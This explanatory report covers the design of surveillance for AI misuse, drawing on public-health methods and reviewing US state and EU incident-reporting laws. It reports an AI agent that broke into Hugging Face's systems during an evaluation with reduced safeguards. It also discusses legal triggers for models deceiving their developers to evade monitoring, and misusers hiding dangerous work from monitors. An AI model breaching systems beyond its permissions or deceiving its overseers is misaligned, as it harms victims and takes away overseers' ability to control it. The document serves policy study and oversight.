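# Designing surveillance systems to detect emerging AI misuse from sparse incidents

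## What AI misuse surveillance is and what it takes from public health

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm, such as committing fraud with a cloned voice or breaking into a company's computers with the help of a coding agent. Surveillance here has its public-health meaning. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001), published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines it as the continuing collection and analysis of data about a health event, and the circulation of the results to people who can act on them. Surveillance of AI misuse would do the same for frauds, intrusions and weapons work, but it is at an early stage. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), AI still lacks the institutions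 for consistent reporting and the methods for interpreting the reports.

Surveillance is hardest at the start, when the evidence of a new kind of misuse is typically two or three unclear reports. A bank's fraud team hears something odd in a caller's voice, or a security firm finds attack code that looks machine-written. Someone at an agency or a company then has to decide whether these are coincidences, misreadings, or the first visible cases of a misuse that is already common. Waiting allows more people to be harmed, but pursuing every oddity takes up investigators' time and, after enough false alarms, exhausts their funders' patience.

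### Misuse, malfunction and unprompted action

An AI system can also contribute to harm that no user intends. In a malfunction, the system makes a mistake in the task its user set. In an unprompted action, the system does something harmful that nobody asked for, perhaps competently, while pursuing another goal.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six mechanisms from more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Three involve intent: misuse, attacks on AI systems, and harm from systems whose developers intend them to be harmful. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from putting a working system in the wrong setting. The paper uses "misuse" only when the user intends harm and the developer does not. The definition above is broader because it also covers a person who uses a purpose-built deepfake app against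 a victim. Hoffmann's scheme has no separate category for unprompted actions.

Misuse and unprompted model actions call for different remedies. A developer can close a misuser's account or refer the matter to the police, but neither step fixes a faulty model. An unprompted action suggests a problem with the developer's own training and containment. First reports often don't show which happened, and an episode from July 2026 shows why.

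Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that month that an autonomous agent had broken into its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion in some detail but said the language model behind it was still unknown. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that the company had not publicly named an attacker, and discussed the breach alongside the AI tools that criminals and state hackers are building. An analyst classifying incidents that day could reasonably have coded this one as misuse. The next day, OpenAI said its own models had caused the breach during an evaluation for which it had deliberately reduced their safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

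Hugging Face had by then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but only OpenAI's knowledge of its own evaluation settled the question. Victims can often work out what an intruder did, but the developer or whoever ran the model has the record of who instructed it, if anyone did. Hoffmann points out that outside observers generally cannot even tell which model a harmful system runs on. Intent is also a spectrum that includes negligence and recklessness. For borderline cases, Hoffmann assumes that harm was unintentional unless evidence suggests otherwise. That default is sensible for a retrospective study, but in a system meant to catch new misuse early, it would exclude many of the most important reports. The opposite default would have misclassified the Hugging Face breach. Health agencies avoid this problem by grading cases as suspected, probable or confirmed, so that a report can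 enter the data before anyone knows its cause.

### What a count of reports contains

Even when every report is correctly labelled, a count of reports is a poor measure of harm. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three quantities that a raw count mixes together, and Mengesha and colleagues name the same three. As an equation:

expected reports = harm per unit of exposure × exposure × reporting probability

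Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of users, conversations or attempted attacks. Reporting probability is the chance that a true case ends up in the data. "Expected" means the long-run average. If the average is four reports a year, two or seven reports in a single year would not be unusual.

Suppose that, from one year to the next, customers of a voice-cloning service make twice as many clips, the company improves its safeguards somewhat, and victims learn from press coverage to recognise a cloned voice and complain.

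| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips made (exposure) | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
| Frauds per million clips | 10 | 7.5 | × 0.75 |
| Frauds | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Reporting probability | 4% | 8% | × 2 |
| Expected reports | 4 | 12 | × 3 |

Reports have tripled, frauds have risen by half, and each clip is a quarter less likely to be used in a fraud. The police need the number of frauds to plan their work, and the company needs the rate per clip to judge its safeguards. Someone who sees only the report counts, 4 and then 12, cannot work out either figure. Reports would also have tripled if use and the reporting rate had stayed the same and each clip had become three times as likely to be used in a fraud.

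Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that, for AI harm in general, a doubling of reports may reflect worse systems, better detection, more reporting or more use, and that these can't be told apart without a measure of exposure. Santoro treats self-driving cars as an exception because regulators can obtain both the number of crashes and the miles driven. Deepfakes have no agreed unit of exposure, which could be files generated, people who see them, or occasions on which one could do damage.

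The gap between reports and rates also appears in real data. Mengesha and colleagues examined conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. This is malfunction rather than misuse, but the same arithmetic applies. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. From OpenAI's published figures and market-share data, the researchers estimated that harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7, while all conversations on the subject tripled from 4 million to 12 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell to a little over half its earlier level. The estimate relies on strong simplifying assumptions, above all that users of every chatbot behave like ChatGPT's, and the researchers gave a weight of only 59% to their conclusion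 that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell. Still, entries rose sixfold while the estimated rate fell, which is a reason for caution about inferring trends from database counts.

### Six filters between an event and a database

The probability that an incident is reported is the product of several probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public incident database. One such event might be a clerk at a small firm paying a false invoice after a call in the cloned voice of the firm's director.

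*Detection* comes first. Someone has to notice the harm, and the firm may mistake the payment for an ordinary bookkeeping error. *Attribution* requires someone to connect the harm with AI, but the clerk may think the caller was a gifted mimic. *Recording* requires that a record be made and survive, which is far from certain for a phone call. *Disclosure* requires the record to reach somebody who reports it, and a firm that fears embarrassment may tell only its bank. *Capture* requires the database's editors or software to find the report, which is less likely if the only account ran in a local Portuguese-language newspaper. Finally, the event has to fall within the database's *scope*. If the bank had stopped the payment, the case would have been a near miss, which some definitions of an incident include and others exclude, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues document in *Open Problems in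 AI Incident Governance* (2026).

If 60% of events pass each filter, then of 1,000 frauds, 600 pass detection, 360 attribution, 216 recording, 130 disclosure, 78 capture and 47 scope, or just under 5%. People overestimate what a database holds partly because no single filter looks disastrous.

The 60% is only an illustration, and the estimate is very sensitive to it. Three reports would correspond to about 64 real events at a pass rate of 60% per filter, about 25 at 70%, and 192 at 50%. Improving a single filter also adds reports, so if a public campaign raises attribution from 60% to 90%, the database grows by half even if misuse stays the same.

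Some events are also more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues note that the biases compound from stage to stage, favouring sudden, dramatic harm to well-resourced, English-speaking victims over slow or diffuse harm in places that few reporters cover. If one kind of misuse passes each of six filters 90% of the time and another, equally common, passes each 30% of the time, the database will hold about 729 cases of the first for every case of the second.

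An empty record is also weak evidence that a harm is absent. If ten events occur and each has a 5% chance of being recorded, the database will more often than not contain none of them. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues, who divide the life of an AI harm into six phases, call the first "No Evidenced Occurrence", which leaves open whether the harm is absent or just unseen.

### Four ways of finding cases

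Health agencies have long faced such losses and have several ways of looking for cases, which differ mainly in who looks.

In *passive* surveillance, an agency waits for doctors and laboratories to send in reports. Murray and Cohen (2016), in *Infectious Disease Surveillance*, give notifiable diseases as the standard example. US authorities added Zika to the national list in January 2016, after an outbreak in South America led to imported cases. The method is cheap and covers a whole country, but it misses cases that doctors fail to diagnose or forget to report. A law that requires AI developers to report certain events works the same way.

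In *active* surveillance, staff go out and search for cases. For polio, health workers search clinics and communities for every case of sudden limp paralysis, because eradication requires tracing them all. Active surveillance can be worthwhile even on a small scale. German and colleagues cite a 1983 hepatitis A programme in Kentucky whose staff solicited reports at a direct cost of about $4,300. The staff found nine cases that the passive system would have missed, and prevented an estimated seven more by treating those patients' contacts. An AI company does active surveillance when it searches its own logs for a suspected pattern of abuse.

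In *sentinel* surveillance, an agency studies a few sites closely instead of aiming for broad coverage. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of more than 100 hospitals in over 54 countries where dedicated staff enrol and test patients with suspected meningitis, pneumonia or sepsis. The data are rich, but Murray and Cohen caution that most sentinel sites serve no defined population, so they can provide case counts but not rates. Close measurement at two or three AI companies would have a similar weakness, since it could not show how much misuse occurs on other companies' models.

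*Event-based* surveillance takes in unstructured information from any source, such as news stories, rumours or a call from an embassy. WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014) contrasts it with indicator-based surveillance, the regular collection of structured data from known and mostly medical sources. Event-based surveillance is the closest public health equivalent of the databases that gather news reports of AI incidents, and its record during the H5N1 bird flu outbreak of 2004 gives some idea of what to expect from them. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* (Samaan, Patel and colleagues, 2005) describes how a WHO regional office followed up 40 rumours in under six weeks. Nine proved true. Half of the rumours about outbreaks in animals were true, but only one of some 24 about humans was. True rumours took 2.7 days on average to verify,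 while false ones took 9.3 days to dismiss, so most of the work went into events that had not happened. The office still judged the exercise worthwhile, because confirmed rumours brought supplies and expert help to affected countries, and prompt denials prevented costly reactions to false ones.

Agencies often combine the methods. Ebola is notifiable year-round, and once an outbreak begins, health workers search for patients and their contacts.

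### How CDC judges a surveillance system

The guidelines by German and colleagues list nine qualities, of which five matter most for AI misuse. (The others are simplicity, flexibility, data quality and stability.)

- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system catches. The term also covers the ability to detect outbreaks.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of reported or flagged events that are true cases. In the bird flu exercise it was 9 out of 40, or 23%.
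- *Timeliness* is the speed with which information moves from one step to the next. In one system the typical case of shigellosis, a bowel infection, reached health officials 11 days after symptoms began, by which time the patient's contacts could have infected others in turn.
- *Representativeness* is the accuracy with which the recorded cases reflect all cases, over time and across places and groups of people.
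- *Acceptability* is the willingness of people and organisations to take part. It depends on the burden of reporting and the protection of confidentiality, among other things, and also on whether those who report ever hear back.

A surveillance system can be useful even if its sensitivity is low. If sensitivity stays roughly constant, the system misses about the same fraction of cases every year, and the trend in reports follows the trend in cases. In the equation above, a constant reporting probability cancels out of any comparison between two years. Constant sensitivity is the main hope for AI incident data, but it is easily disrupted. German and colleagues warn that heightened awareness or a new diagnostic test can change sensitivity, and both are common in the early period of any new misuse.

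Sensitivity also trades off against positive predictive value, and the tradeoff is worse for rare events. For example, an automated monitor might flag 90% of conversations involving misuse and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If one conversation in ten involves misuse, about nine flags in ten are correct. If only one in 10,000 does, a million conversations contain 100 true cases. The same monitor flags 90 of them along with 9,999 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. New kinds of misuse are by definition rare at first, so anyone looking for them must expect mostly false alarms or accept missing most cases.

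Timeliness may be the weakest point of public data on AI. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days among 75 self-driving-car incidents in the AI Incident Database. Health agencies have not solved early detection either. In a later framework on outbreaks, CDC acknowledged that nobody had established whether surveillance systems are useful for detecting them early, and that false alarms can be expensive to investigate.

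### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

People who misuse AI usually try to hide it, whereas sick people mostly want a diagnosis and their doctors have little reason to conceal one. Fear did keep some Ebola patients away from hospitals, and health workers had to search for them in the community, but such cases are exceptions. The most skilled misusers are probably the least likely to be reported, because they are better at concealment, so the recorded cases will lean towards the less skilled. Misuse is also harder to confirm. A laboratory can identify the bacterium behind a case of meningitis, but no comparable test shows that a model wrote a given email.

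People who misuse AI also adapt, as pathogens do. After a vaccine suppresses some strains of pneumococcus, strains outside the vaccine may spread, and Murray and Cohen say surveillance should track this. But evolution is undirected, whereas a fraudster who loses an account can rephrase the request or move to another company's model the same afternoon. Someone with the right hardware can run an openly published model where no company keeps a log. A drop in detected cases may therefore mean that a safeguard worked or that the offenders left, so the assumption of constant sensitivity fails when defenders most need it, which is when they are judging whether a safeguard worked.

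Misusers choose their targets, which makes measures of exposure unreliable. Mengesha and colleagues say their method is harder to apply to intentional harm. It assumes that risk builds up with recorded use, but attackers don't disclose their use, and failed attacks go unreported. They tried to classify three kinds of deliberate harm and could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the third, voice-clone fraud, only by using a broad population as the denominator, which they call "a rather weak denominator". The number of people whom fraudsters tried to deceive would have been more useful.

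AI misuse is easier to monitor than disease in one respect, because a company that hosts an AI model can record every request, while no health agency has a log of every contact between germs and people. However, the company owns that record. Sidhu and colleagues add that no single actor can see every sign of harm, because cloud providers, firms that build products on a model, and victims hold some of the evidence. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

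### Three views and four disputed questions

Proposals for monitoring AI misuse differ over where to find the missing information. Some would legally require developers to report defined events to an authority, as the EU and California have begun to do. Others would gather whatever reports exist from the press and volunteers, then adjust the counts statistically for exposure and under-reporting. A third group would start by measuring misuse in AI companies' own records, which contain traces of both misuse and ordinary use.

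The disagreement is over four questions. What should count as a case when intent is unclear and the harm may not have happened yet? Can anyone correct a count for missed cases when offenders try to avoid detection? How few reports can justify action? And will the people who know about misuse report it in time, when many of them work for the companies whose products made it possible?

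## The case for requiring developers to report defined events

A company that hosts an AI model can keep its evidence of misuse to itself unless a law requires disclosure. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that AI companies know far more than governments about the technology and its risks, and that a legal duty to report narrows this gap because it covers serious events that companies might prefer not to disclose. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, outsiders learned whose models were responsible because OpenAI chose to tell them.

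Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). The paper, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. In parts of cybersecurity, the US government had already moved from voluntary standards to mandates.

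A reporting duty acts mainly on two of the six filters between an event and a database, disclosure and capture. A developer that knows of a case has to pass it on, and an official register receives it. In the earlier illustration, 47 of 1,000 frauds passed through six filters that each let through 60%. Raising disclosure and capture to 95% would more than double that figure, to about 117. Most frauds would still be missing, largely because nobody noticed them, linked them with AI or kept a record.

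A narrow duty to report only a few grave events lets officials read every report and follow it up. If every developer applies the same written criteria, officials can also compare reports across companies and years. A fine also requires a clear breach. A state attorney general can prove that a company knew of 60 deaths and didn't report them, but under a duty to report "significant misuse", the company could easily dispute whether it had to report. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who wants reporting to focus on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities.

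A narrow scope probably also helped the first such law, California's SB 53, to pass. An analysis for the State Assembly called it much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

### The three state laws

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The reporting duty falls on "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents". The statute, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), lists four:

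1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changes or copies them, in a way "that results in death or bodily injury".
2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
3. Someone dies or suffers physical injury because of a loss of control over a frontier model.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

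The second event depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers both the scale of harm and the model's conduct. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed certain acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Those acts are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

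SB 53 has a second definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower protections, which is easy to confuse with the first. This definition also counts unauthorised access to model weights even if it leads only to property damage, and it covers general-purpose models below the frontier threshold. Neither extension applies to the developer's duty to report.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. On the official form, the developer provides only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier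 Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, members of the public can also submit reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must send an anonymised, aggregated summary to the legislature and the governor each year, starting on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest company that can be fined, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Frontier developers with less revenue must also report but face no such fine.

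New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four events but requires developers to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty that began only once an incident had definitely occurred, but legislative leaders negotiated the stricter version, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The "reasonable belief" standard is closer to the health agencies' practice of accepting suspected cases. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

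Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Under the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and some duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as placing incident reporting among the later duties. However, in the senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 2028 date applies to published safety frameworks and annual audits, and the reporting section has no later date of its own.

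Reporting deadlines in all three states depend on what the developer knows, so a company that rarely looks for misuse will have little to report. The Illinois audits may therefore matter for surveillance too. Each large developer's framework must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents, and an outside auditor will check whether the company follows it.

### Misuse that the state laws reach and miss

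Because the three states define reportable events identically, their laws cover the same kinds of misuse by customers. Suppose a customer gets expert-level help with a biological weapon from a frontier model. The developer must report the resulting attack if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but apparently has nothing to report if police arrest the customer before the attack. The 24-hour rule does not fill this gap, since it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, such as a recipe from a published textbook, regardless of how many people die from its use.

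Whether a cyberattack must be reported depends on how closely the attacker supervises the model. A criminal who directs an AI agent step by step through a hospital network is providing human oversight, so the attack would seem to fall outside the definition even if it caused $2 billion in losses. If the criminal instead gives the agent a target and leaves it alone, the attack could trigger a report, but only if it reaches the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. These criteria are an odd choice for surveillance, because the first intrusions of a new kind are likely to be smaller and more closely supervised.

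Ordinary fraud is even further from the threshold. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention a scam that cost $25.6 million. To qualify, it would have to be about 40 times larger, and a frontier model would have to run it without meaningful supervision. A specialist voice-cloning company has no duty to report if its models are trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sexual deepfakes rarely cause the kind of injury or loss these laws cover.

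Developers need not report the theft of model weights until it leads to death or injury, which is arguably the worst gap in the reporting rules. A thief with a copy of a frontier model can run it unmonitored and share it with others.

Only the fourth event requires no physical harm or financial loss. Its drafters probably had a model's unprompted behaviour in mind, but a customer might also trigger it by instructing an agent to hide dangerous work from the developer's monitors. The wording applies regardless of who prompted the deception.

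### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for recruitment and credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice, the aims of this reporting include detecting risks early and enabling quick action. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

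Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act's definition requires that harm has occurred, but some summaries are looser. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, for example, includes events in which a system "may cause" these harms.

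The EU has postponed part of this regime through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is now in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it moved the obligations for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Article 73 is in another chapter, so it still applies from August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those delayed, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

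Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of December 2026, Article 55 and SB 53 are in force, the New York and Illinois laws are weeks from taking effect, and Article 73 has mostly yet to take effect.

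A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with Article 55, replaces "without undue delay" with fixed limits. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. For infrastructure disruption and deaths, a reasonable suspicion that the AI system was a cause is enough to require a report. Developers must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An investigator would learn much more from these reports than from California's short statement.

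| | EU, Article 55 | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Usual deadline | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
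| Recipient | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First annual summary | None required by Article 55 | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

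The EU rules cover more misuse than the state laws do. A single death is enough to require a report, whether or not a human supervised the model. If a customer used a covered model to plan an attack that killed one person, the developer would probably have to report it. Under the Code, the developer would also have to report stolen weights within five days, even if nobody had used them yet. act legal's summary of the five-day category includes cyberattacks, so a customer's intrusion with a hosted model might qualify even if it injured nobody. The category's scope is uncertain. The Commission has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that it leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk.

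A foiled plot would still go unreported in the EU, because it caused no harm. A small voice-cloning company would usually escape both duties, since its model is unlikely to reach 10²⁵ operations and its product is not on the high-risk list. On 2 December 2026 the EU began to prohibit apps that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, but the ban does not require anyone to report the victims. Once Article 73 takes practical effect, it should add reports of deliberate abuse of high-risk systems, such as an employer using hiring software to exclude an ethnic group.

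### Proposals for a wider duty

Many supporters of mandatory reporting think the American triggers are too narrow. Three of the four require physical injury or enormous loss, and Arnold and Llerena point out that governments and the public will already know about most disasters on that scale. To apply the fourth, a developer must decide whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk rose, but a report ought to help answer those questions. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), whereas OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

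Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how informative an event could be. Developers would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The theft of a model would count even if nobody was harmed. The regulator could revise the list as some events became familiar and new ones appeared. It would also have powers to investigate when a short report was not enough. New York already has some of this flexibility, because its new office may consider additional reporting requirements when it writes rules.

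A rule that required developers to report unexpected events would catch much more misuse than one based on deaths. A developer might report the first customer who used an agent to run an entire extortion campaign, even if the campaign raised only a few thousand dollars. But "unexpected" is harder to enforce than "more than 50 people", and two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the same event was unexpected. The broader rule would therefore lose some of the comparability that makes the narrower one attractive.

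Zaheed Kara's brief for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, makes seven recommendations. Kara would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious events, including serious near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an action to the agent that took it, and plan fixes. Regulators would check that the fixes were carried out and that other companies heard about the lessons. Governments would pilot "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

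Several of these proposals would affect filters that a duty to report alone would not. Rules on data preservation would improve recording, and better tracing of agents would improve attribution. Near misses matter most when cases are rare. If 19 of every 20 attempts at a new kind of misuse fail, counting the failures as well as the successes would give investigators 20 times as many attempts to study.

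People disagree about whether reporting near misses should be compulsory. In a CSET paper, Dixon and Frase propose a mixed system in which organisations must report certain incidents, professionals and others can voluntarily report events outside the mandate, and the public and journalists have their own channel. They argue that each kind of reporting is inadequate on its own. They would also require a common minimum of information in every report, so that analysts can combine them. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents, as transport safety boards do after crashes.

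Wei and Heim explain why it might be better to keep the channels apart. They compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides, and identified seven choices that designers face:

- whether the goal is learning or accountability
- who reports, and to whom
- whether reports concern safety, rights or security
- how close an event must come to causing harm
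- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next

The first choice, between learning and accountability, affects most of the others. Few systems pursue both, because people who expect a fine are less willing to describe their mistakes. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need two systems. Kara's proposal, compulsory reporting of near misses with a safe harbour, tries to achieve both in one system. That may be easier for misuse than for malfunctions, since the customer is the main wrongdoer in a misuse case and a foiled attempt may even reflect well on the company.

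Wei and Heim also favour collecting reports from several kinds of people. They cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in which an estimated 91% of cases reached the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%. The agency runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. For AI misuse, the equivalent groups might be banks, cloud companies and police forces. All of them see harm that a developer does not, and the state laws don't require any of them to report it.

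Other proposals would go further and treat AI development like an inherently dangerous industry. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. It would make reporting incidents after a model's release a legal requirement, so that governments can counter threats to national security.

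Congress has not enacted a general reporting duty for AI developers. By mid-2025, Wei and Heim had found bills to establish or explore voluntary reporting at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They had also found White House memoranda that required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* describes a more recent proposal that would make reporting compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary.

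The three states have prepared for a federal system. Each can let developers meet its requirement by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, so its office would continue to learn about incidents if a federal agency took over.

### The risk of too many reports

The main practical objection to a broad reporting duty is that it would bury serious cases under trivial ones. Companies that fear being fined for not reporting have reason to report anything that might qualify, and a regulator with a small staff could spend its time on failed jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) and crude scam emails. Thierer told Bloomberg Government that disclosure mandates can backfire and "not produce information that's all that useful", and added that reports could expose companies to lawsuits. Wei and Heim describe one very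 broad rule, a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires providers of generative AI to report any "illegal content" to the government.

The objection is serious because, as with the bird flu rumours, most of the work would go into events that prove unimportant. An AI service with hundreds of millions of users could generate more reports in a week than a disease agency receives about a rare infection in a decade. Even a diligent regulator might miss the few that describe something new.

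Supporters of a broad duty reply that the range of events it covers can be set separately from the burden of reporting them. Arnold and Llerena would accept a wide range of events if each report is short, and would require demanding disclosures only for the narrow categories in today's laws. Companies could report less urgent events in periodic summaries, and during an emergency they could send a simple notice first and the details later. The EU regime already lets providers group similar incidents if they meet the earliest incident's deadline, according to act legal. A representative of the Future Society, a policy organisation, told Bloomberg Government that a well-designed system would reduce companies' legal risk, since they have to show in court that they acted reasonably.

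The number of staff needed to handle reports depends heavily on the system's design. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a broad duty produces 5,000 reports a year. If officials spent 100 hours on each, they would need 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 full-time staff. If they spent half an hour on each and another 100 hours on each of the 50 most important, they would need 7,500 hours, or four or five staff.

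That calculation depends on officials picking the right 50. The first report of a new misuse may look like a minor case of an old one, and an official who spends half an hour on a short statement could easily miss the difference. Grouping makes this harder if a company has already counted the unusual case in a total. A sensible compromise would let companies aggregate familiar misuse but require a separate report, with a description of the method, whenever their investigators see a technique for the first time. California's first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, may show how many reports a narrow trigger produces, but it will be little help in estimating how many a broad one would.

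## The case for collecting public reports and adjusting them for use

Most misuse is too small for these reporting laws to cover, but some still reaches the news. In January 2026, scammers reportedly sent a couple in St. Petersburg, Florida, an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy to get money for a vet's bill. In April, scammers tried the same trick on a family in Deltona, also in Florida. A police officer who saw only one of these cases could not have noticed a pattern, but *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists them side by side, as incidents 1477 and 1478 of the AI Incident Database.

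Supporters argue that public sources already exist, cover developers of every size and harms of every kind, and can be used without any company's permission. Newspapers can still report on a small voice-cloning company that falls outside both the American and European reporting duties.

Companies are also unlikely to volunteer the information. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected companies and governments to contribute their own records, but he concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that after eight years this has not happened as hoped. A company that writes a candid account of a harm may have to hand it to the people suing it. Governments find it politically easier to collect data on security flaws than data that could make powerful companies liable. GovAI points out that even with reporting laws in force, the public learned of the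 recent incidents involving AI agents from independent researchers, AI firms, the companies the agents breached, and government evaluators.

Anyone can also recount incidents in public records under a different definition. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to process every report in the AI Incident Database and classify the incidents under several schemes at once. Nobody outside California's government can do this with the confidential statements that developers send to Cal OES.

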